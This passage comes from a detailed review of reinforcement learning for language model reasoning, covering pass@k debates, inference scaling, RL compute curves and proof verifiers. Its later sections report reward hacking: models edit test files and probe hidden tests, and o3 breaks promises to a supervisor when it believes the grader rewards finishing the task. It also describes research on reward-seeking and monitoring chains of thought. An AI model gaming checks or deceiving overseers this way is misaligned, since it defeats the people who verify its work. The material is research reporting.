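| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

The gains reported in ProRL were therefore real, but the losses were more than three times as large. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics. On a few kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of the model stayed ahead of the base model even at the largest number of tries tested. On a graph-colouring task, that earlier version was right 96% of the time on one try, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 tries.

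With this many tries, guessing is a much bigger problem on the AIME. The base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 exam within 8,192 tries and the trained model solved 83.3%, but guessing random numbers would solve more than either model did. The trained model's losses on other tasks are harder to dismiss. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the base model solved 40% of the questions within 1,024 tries and the trained model solved 30%.

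### Models with a known education

All these comparisons are limited because outsiders don't know what a commercial base model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this limitation in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by training small models from scratch on problems they had generated themselves.

Their program builds a network of quantities, each calculated from others, then turns it into a word problem about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Because the program has the whole network, it can check every step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

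They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations.

On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' result. But training on longer problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. These gains shrank or vanished when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

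In a second experiment, they varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular setting, such as the school. Reinforcement learning on school problems failed when such problems made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%. When the simplest school problems, with two operations each, made up 1% of the data, the model learned to solve school problems with 20 operations.

They also tested mid-training, which is further pretraining on selected material before reinforcement learning. For the same total computation, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Adding credit for correct steps to the reward raised pass@1 on those problems by another 4 to 5%.

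Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence about cause in this dispute, because they changed one thing at a time and knew exactly what the models had been trained on. But their models were tiny and did school arithmetic, and large models doing olympiad problems may behave differently.

### Problems the base model never solves

In many cases where only the trained model solved a problem, the base model had just been unlucky. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, giving each eight tries per problem. It then followed up 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In most of them, the base model succeeded when given more tries, or the trained model's success did not recur. The difference remained in only five cases (3.5%).

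Yang also found that some of the improvement in pass@1 did not come from better reasoning. When the token limit was tight, trained models did better mainly because they finished in time. When the base model had enough tokens, the trained model was more reliable on problems that both could solve. But all 20 models started from models that already reasoned at length, so Yang's results don't cover the step from an ordinary base model to R1-Zero.

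*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small Qwen mathematics model. After training, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong, but the base model could also solve all 29 within 64 tries. Longer training did modestly improve its reasoning.

Some evidence that training adds ability is weaker than it looks because it relies on few tries. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a model gradually learned to solve programming problems it had failed in all 16 tries. But a model with a 1% chance of success on each try would fail all 16 about 85% of the time. In *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, the trained model's best of two attempts beat its base model's best of 16. That is a large improvement, but Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds of tries to catch up with the trained ones.

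*AuXSpec* (2026) has a stronger counterexample. Its developers trained a model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. Given 256 tries at each test problem, the model solved 85.7% of them before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version missed, and missed only one that the earlier version solved. The gap was still shrinking, from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

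Some of the disagreement may come from how the models were trained before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the same model first learned from worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. Havrilla and colleagues' figures from 2024 show much the same difference.

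### How rare is too rare?

Training can reinforce a skill only if the model already uses it successfully some of the time. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often the model has to succeed. They trained small models on puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another.

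Whether a run learned to switch depended on the expected number of groups in which switching would succeed at least once. About one run in ten learned it with about 10 such groups, half with 35, and nine in ten with 80. When the pretraining games showed the switch in at most one of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the model even less likely to try it. But when the researchers repeated the one-in-232 case with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

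This helps explain why short runs seem only to bring out abilities the model already had. R1-Zero's training included about 333,000 groups, so a skill that succeeded in only one group in 10,000 would still have succeeded about 33 times. The threshold of 35 depends on the model and the training method, but a large company's run may be able to reinforce skills that succeed too rarely to be learned in a university's experiment.

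The runs that learned to switch usually did so for all nine tools in the test. In one run, the model never tried switching for one of the tools and still learned to do it, because it had learned the general rule from the other tools.

Other researchers make rare successes more common. *POPE* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model found no correct answer to more than half of a standard set of training problems in 32 tries each, so it gives the model some guidance on hard problems during training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes starting the model partway through a correct solution that it had once found by luck. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a stronger model write solutions to problems at the limit of the student's ability before each round of reinforcement learning. This raised average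 pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. With this method the student no longer learns from answers alone, but it used written solutions to only about 20 problems per round.

### What is left of each position

The claim that a base model sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve is false as a general rule. The controlled study is enough to refute it, and the specification-writing model is a realistic counterexample. A narrower claim holds up well. When researchers train a model for a modest time on familiar kinds of mathematics, it mostly gains reliability on problems it could already solve within a few hundred tries, and it often loses some rare solutions.

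However, nobody has shown that a reward for correct answers can create a skill from nothing. It is more defensible to claim that the reward can combine skills from pretraining into solutions that the base model almost never writes, if the training problems are hard but within the model's reach and the run is long enough. R1-Zero had a strong base model, hard problems and a long run, so its training may well have done some of this. But most of these tests used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and they can't show how much of R1-Zero's improvement was new ability.

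The two positions are also closer than they sound. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 tries, so it would probably fail even if given 128 tries. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it solves the problem in about 36% of single tries. The model could already do every step, but on a test that scores only whole problems, this improvement would count as a new ability.

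## 2025 to 2026: how the gains grow with training and thinking time

Training a model to reason can help it make better use of the same number of tokens or good use of many more. R1-Zero improved in both ways during training, so its rising scores don't show how much each contributed. The two differ in cost because a developer pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone asks a question.

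*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, on a collection of mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, so R1 solved two and a half times as many problems with about 12 times as many tokens.

### Why more attempts don't replace a longer chain

With that many tokens, GPT-4o could have answered each problem 12 times and taken a majority vote, but this would probably not have helped much. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote over 64 answers raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one answer.

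If a model solves a problem 10% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 25% of the time, voting over more sampled answers makes that wrong answer more certain to win.

Separate attempts also waste work because each one starts from the beginning. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 32 tries, so the model writes 160 steps on average to produce one correct solution, and it still can't identify which solution is correct. If it could detect and redo each wrong step, it would need about two tries per step, or ten steps in all. Real models miss some of their mistakes, so they save less work.

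OpenAI's plot of o1's accuracy against thinking time could not show this advantage by itself. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force sampling can also produce a nearly straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The comparison between R1 and GPT-4o is better evidence, although the two models differ in more than their training to reason. Separate attempts are much more useful when a program can pick out the correct one, as Brown and colleagues found with software bugs.

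### How much of the gain comes from longer chains

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the gains from training from the gains from longer thinking in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. This requires comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from. Ord used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can think for different numbers of tokens, and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

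Ord plotted the newer model's accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the points lay close to a straight line. Ord then used the line to estimate the newer model's accuracy at the number of tokens the older model used. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from training at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer chains of thought.

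| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published two months earlier, had compared the same two models and found that training and extra thinking contributed about equally to the gain. It measured the gain by how much more pretraining computation would have produced the same score. The total was about a factor of ten, though individual estimates ranged from one to a hundred. Because the two contributions multiply, an even split means a factor of about three from each.

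The two analyses disagree partly because Epoch AI credited training alone for the gains the newer model showed with extended thinking switched off. Even in that mode, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, and Ord counts the benefit of this extra text as a gain from length.

Both splits are less definite than they look, because the two sources of improvement depend on each other. Ord in effect trains the model first and then lengthens its answers. If the older model instead wrote 30 times as much before any training, GPT-4o's small gain from voting suggests that the extra text would achieve little, and nearly all of the improvement would be attributed to training. Ord's percentages are a good guide to how much of the gain requires extra spending on each question, but they don't show that training contributed only a fifth of it. Ord agrees that training taught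 the model to use long chains productively.

### Whether the extra cost is permanent

One reply to this argument is that the text from long thinking can become training data. If a model solves a hard problem in 30,000 tokens, its developer can train the next model on the solution, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the moves its search selected. DeepSeek did this when it fine-tuned R1 on about 600,000 reasoning examples from an earlier version. The computation used for long thinking then serves partly as training computation. But a model that learns from long chains will usually write long chains too, so this reply works best if the next model can also learn to reach the answer in less text.

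Some training shortens the reasoning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose reward included a penalty for thinking time. On the AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its answers grew longer again and its accuracy rose further.

Prices have also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score dropped by a factor of five to ten each year, because of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. At that rate, falling prices would offset a thirtyfold increase in cost in about a year and a half to two years. Reaching the best scores at any given time could still be expensive.

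Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for tracking a model's cost relative to a person doing the same work, rather than the number of tokens it uses. People also take longer over larger tasks, so if a model moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and uses ten times as many tokens, its relative cost stays the same. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the proposed measure without providing evidence for that suspicion. The argument doesn't affect Ord's comparisons, because both models in them answered the same questions.

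### What more training buys

OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in training computation from o1 to o3. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, this increase was almost certainly in reinforcement learning, not total training. In a chart from OpenAI's launch video, AIME scores rise from about 25% for an early version of o1 to about 88% for o3, with a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

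Accuracy rises more slowly with training than with thinking. In OpenAI's original curves for o1, 100 times as much training raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. The gain from thinking was nearly twice as large, so ten times as much training raised accuracy about as much as roughly three times as much thinking.

This was still worthwhile for developers, because reinforcement learning started out as a tiny part of total training computation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's run used 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining. Epoch AI had estimated about 20% for R1 before DeepSeek published its costs. Starting from 3.75%, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation raises the total by only a third. Once reinforcement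 learning uses as much computation as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected the period when reinforcement learning took little computation to end within about a year if companies kept increasing that computation tenfold every few months. Its growth would then slow to that of training computation as a whole, about fourfold a year. That July, Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had already used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, though the chart had no numbers.

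### The shape of the training curve

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long training run from its early part, as researchers could already do for pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, tested the model on them every 100 steps, and fitted this curve to the results:

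$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, $R_C$ is the model's average accuracy after that much training, and $R_0$ is its accuracy at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches if training continues indefinitely. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to achieve half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises around that point. With $B = 2$, close to the value for their best method, the curve gives:

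| Training computation | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 6% |
| Half of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 20% |
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50% |
| Twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 80% |
| Four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 94% |

This curve is S-shaped when computation is plotted on a logarithmic axis, and its middle looks almost straight. A company that has trained only as far as the middle will see steady gains and no sign of a limit.

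The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, and it predicted the second half closely.

They also found that different training methods have different ceilings, and that a method that leads in a short run can fall behind in a longer one. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many details that researchers had argued over, such as whether to divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling and barely moved the ceiling. Most trials before o1 were short, so they were poor evidence of which method would eventually do best.

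Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling on performance. A model therefore gets some of the benefit of more training only if it can write long answers, which is another reason to doubt that the gains from training and thinking time can be cleanly separated.

A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the training computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which studies the question in chess, notes that such curves treat the starting model as fixed. The ceiling $A$ applies only to a particular model, method and set of problems, all of which a developer can change.

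Companies' own reports from 2026 mostly show gains that follow a straight line. Meta reports that Muse Spark's accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that the model also kept improving on tasks it had not trained on. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a similar climb for MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of steps. These results don't contradict the S-curve, since the middle of that curve would also look straight.

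Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the results, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The two fits were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-curve had predicted.

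The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. Developers can therefore predict fairly well how doubling this kind of training will affect results in mathematics. They cannot reliably predict the effect of another hundredfold increase, because the two shapes diverge and nobody can tell from the early data which one a run will follow.

### When longer thinking hurts

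Longer thinking can also make answers worse. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, cite several studies in which accuracy on mathematics and logic problems fell as chains grew longer, or rose and then fell. Researchers call this overthinking.

Some of this may only reflect that models write more on problems they find hard. But length can also do real harm. Suppose that each time a model reviews its answer, it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones:

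| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any review | 30% | 90% |
| After one review | 42.5% | 87.5% |
| After many reviews | About 80% | About 80% |

Thinking longer helps on hard questions but hurts on easy ones, so a model gains from a larger thinking budget only if it also learns when to stop.

Larger models don't necessarily reason more concisely. Laber and colleagues tested five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. When asked to add up a list of numbers, the smallest model could typically handle about 26 numbers and the largest 364. But the larger models used about as many tokens as the smaller ones to reach a correct answer. This may simply be because all five were trained on R1's output and copied its long-windedness.

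### How much of the progress by late 2026 comes from this training

The best scores in 2026 were far above those of o1 and o3. When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers accounts for part of these gains, but outsiders can't measure how much. Between those two dates, companies also improved their pretraining, data and tools, and some used many models at once. Meta, for example, offers a mode in which several copies of Muse Spark reason in parallel and work together. In that mode, the model scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning would require comparing the same model with and without it, using the same tools and the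 same number of tokens. No company has published such a comparison for its best model.

The general pace of progress gives a rough idea of how much newer methods contributed. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If everything else had continued at the old pace, newer methods would account for nearly half of the progress since then. If gains from pretraining slowed, as many people in the industry believe, the newer methods' share would be larger. But the faster pace began five months before OpenAI announced o1, so the timing fits this explanation only loosely.

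According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by using a smaller model and concentrating on the training that comes after pretraining. OpenAI probably chose this approach because the later training was producing larger gains for the same amount of computation.

The gains are probably largest in mathematics and programming, as they were with o1, and companies have also put the most effort into these areas. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined in August 2025, reasoning models did essentially no better than their predecessors, for example at working out where a photograph was taken.

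## 2025 to 2026: where a reward for the answer alone falls short

Rewarding only the answer favors sound reasoning only to the extent that sound reasoning makes the right answer more likely. Suppose a model has to find the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by drawing a straight line between every pair of five points on its edge. For one, two, three and four points, the answers are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the model may guess that the number doubles each time and answer 16. That is correct and earns the full reward, so training would reinforce the doubling rule. But the rule is false, because it gives 32 for six points and the right answer is 31.

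Wen and colleagues explained that training still tends to make sound chains of thought more common because they reach the correct answer more often than faulty ones. Sound chains lose this advantage on problems where a shortcut works just as well.

By 2025, models trained on final answers were getting nearly everything right on competitions like the AIME. But *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

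### A grader for whole proofs

A proof has no short answer to compare with a key. A program can check a proof in a formal language such as Lean, but most mathematicians write in ordinary language, and DeepSeek had left such proofs out of R1's training. For DeepSeekMath-V2, the company trained a verifier to grade ordinary-language proofs and a generator to write them.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an existing model attempt them. Mathematicians graded a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and give it a score. As long as it kept to the required format, its reward was

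$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s$ is the mathematician's grade and $s'$ is the verifier's.

The verifier was rewarded only for its final score, so it could give a bad proof the right low score while listing faults that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore asked mathematicians to grade the verifier's critiques too, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the critiques, as judged by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

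The generator had a different problem. When DeepSeek asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Huang and colleagues had seen similarly poor self-assessment in 2023. DeepSeek responded by rewarding honest self-assessment:

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high if the generator gives its own proof the same score and supports it with an accurate critique. If the critique is otherwise perfect, the rewards are:

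| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a proof scores higher by reporting the failure than by presenting a flawed proof as correct. It scores higher still if it finds and fixes the flaws before giving its final answer.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new examples to learn from. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used meta-verification to confirm the faults it reported. If enough critiques of a proof were confirmed, the proof received the lowest score any of them gave, and if no run found a real fault, it received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

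DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked its proofs for both competitions.

The competition results also relied on a program outside the model, much like the explicit search that R1 had done without. The program started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. In each round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques and had the model write one revision per pair, or 512 in total. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the faults in its proof, which makes a failed proof much less misleading.

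In a separate test of 91 problems, with one attempt at each, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. This is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek used its own verifier for the grading and had trained the generator to score well with that verifier.

### Is this a process reward?

DeepSeekMath-V2 supports part of the old case for process rewards, that the reasoning should be judged as well as the result, but it doesn't support rewarding each step separately. The generator receives one reward at the end of its response, and GRPO spreads the credit over all the tokens, as it did for R1-Zero. The verifier grades only the finished proof, so false starts in the thinking beforehand aren't penalized, whereas a process reward model of the 2023 kind would have given them low scores.

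The method also avoids two of the three problems that led DeepSeek to abandon process rewards, since nobody has to define a step or label one. The third remains, because a learned grader is prone to reward hacking and needs retraining as the solver changes. DeepSeek accepted this problem because proofs have no answer key to grade against.

Step rewards may still help where a reliable step checker exists, as in the controlled study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, which used a program that had access to every correct step. The study gives little evidence about whether an imperfect step grader would help more on olympiad problems than spending the same computation on more training with an answer key.

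### Tasks with no agreed answer

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof has a fatal gap, but people don't agree in the same way on how best to write a condolence letter or advise someone on a career, so for tasks like these developers train reward models on people's preferences.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek trained a model with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising but the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The model was learning to write responses that the reward model scored highly, which made its reasoning worse. DeepSeek therefore used the helpfulness reward model only briefly in R1's training.

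Replacing the reward model with a language model that explains its judgement doesn't remove the problem, as shown by Gupta and Joshi's case of the solver that mostly answered "Thought Process:". DeepSeek's proof verifier had written grading rules (rubrics), a second grader to catch invented faults, and a steady supply of new proofs to learn from. Developers could copy all of this for essays or advice, but they would still need experts who agree on the grades.

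### Programs that check answers can be fooled too

A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned grader, but only if the model can't interfere with it. Redwood Research trained two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. R1-Zero could not have done this on a mathematics problem, because it could only write an answer. An agent with access to files and tools has many more ways to get the reward without solving the task.

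Commercial models do this too. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal information about the hidden tests. In METR's usual test setup, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model.

Learning to cheat may also affect how a model behaves in other situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracks reward hacking during the training of Olmo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and reports some broader misbehaviour alongside it.

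### What happened to the safety argument

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues hoped that developers would adopt process supervision because it seemed to make models both safer and more capable, which meant a negative alignment tax. R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 undermined the capability argument. Judging by DeepSeek's experience, a developer who rewarded each step for safety would now have to pay for the grading without getting a model that solved problems any better, so the alignment tax looked positive.

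The safety concern remained, and it now applied to the most capable models. Ought's 2022 essay had warned that a model rewarded for results might get them in ways nobody wanted, and editing the test files fits that description.

OpenAI's approach with o1 was nearly the reverse of process supervision. It wanted to read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, so it avoided training the chain to please anyone. Rewarding steps that look good encourages a model to write them whether or not they reflect what it is doing. However, leaving the steps ungraded doesn't guarantee that people can follow them. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* points out that reasoning can become less readable under training pressure.

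The old hope has partly come true for proofs. A proof has no final answer to reward, so judging the reasoning works better, and this gives developers a commercial reason to do it.

### Does the model want to solve the problem or please the grader?

A model trained with a checker may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the checker rewards and produce that. Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the checker is right, nobody can tell from the model's answers which of the two it learned. DeepSeek deliberately encouraged something close to reward-seeking in its proof generator, which it describes as "explicitly aware of its reward function". This is fairly harmless when the user wants a correct proof and the grader rewards one.

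Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI found a way to measure the tendency. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which OpenAI summarised as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. In these, the grader preferred one style of programming, such as double quotation marks, and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred single ones. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

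$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. The first term is for the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$, and the second is for the copy that believes the grader prefers the alternative. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents include the second party to rule out an innocent explanation. If they described only the grader's taste, a model might adopt it because it assumed users shared it.

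They tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents put two of those other parties in conflict, the gap changed much less.

A further experiment put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

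| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before the researchers gave it any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. The 9% is striking because the model became honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though its documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

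The method also picked out Redwood Research's two cheating models. On one style of programming, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. In that run, the increase was clear on only two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result is hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. Olmo's training may also have been too different from o3's to produce the tendency.

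### Why a habit can spread when nobody rewards it

Nobody at OpenAI needed to reward o3 for thinking about its grader. A habit spreads during training if answers that show it earn more than average, even if the reward takes no account of the habit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection is

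$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, s)}{\bar{r}}$$

where $s$ is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if not, $r$ is the reward, and a bar means an average. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to earn more.

Suppose a model guesses what the grader checks in 10% of its answers, and those answers are right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training keeps only the correct answers and the model learns to match them, the share of answers that involve this guessing rises to 11.8% after one round. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. The habit can't spread if no answer shows it at the start.

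Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, develops a more detailed account, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training methods.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely. If a developer divides the same training among 100 kinds of task instead of one, a trick that works on only one kind gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while guessing what the grader will reward can be reinforced on all 100. In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking wins out over such tricks even if it is very rare at the start. Useful general habits, such as checking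 one's work, should benefit from variety for the same reason. The Price equation can track both reward-seeking and these useful habits, but only after someone has thought to look for them and found a way to score them.

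## Who predicted it before September 2024, and on what grounds

Before o1, several people wrote that language models would improve greatly if they could think for longer, and a few expected reinforcement learning to teach them how. None of the best-known forecasts included the idea that rewarding only the final answer would be enough.

A forecaster could be right or wrong separately about the date of the result and about each of its four parts: the use of reinforcement learning, a reward based only on the answer, a single chain of thought without an outside search algorithm, and gains from more computation.

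Forerunners of an invention are easy to find once it exists. In late 2023, amid rumours about OpenAI's Q* project, one forum commenter suggested that the trick might turn out to be a tiny change to an equation. People would then dig up obscure earlier work and say they had known it all along, which wouldn't mean that the trick had been easy to find. The commenter said this had already happened with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. A fair assessment of who predicted a result therefore has to rest on what people wrote or said at the time. Later memories count for less because people already know the outcome.

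### Lessons from games

In February 2023, Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, said in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), that developers were spending more and more on training language models while the cost of each answer stayed fixed. In poker and Go, using more computation on each decision had brought huge gains, but the methods were specific to those games. Brown thought "a truly general way" of doing this would unlock a lot of potential.

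Brown was right about thinking time a year and a half before o1, but called the general method an open question and gave no date for it. The published highlights of the interview don't mention reinforcement learning on language models, rewards or chains of thought. Brown then joined OpenAI, where the o1 team spent a long time looking for the method.

*RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides, describes an annual contest between poker programs that had become a race to build bigger models. In 2015, Brown's team at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four professionals to 80,000 hands, and its program lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. After that experience, it was natural for Brown to ask what bigger models were missing.

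According to the notes to Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown has since added that reasoning models could only have come after GPT-4. This fits the evidence that weaker base models found too few correct solutions to learn from, but it is an explanation after the fact. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 in February 2023.

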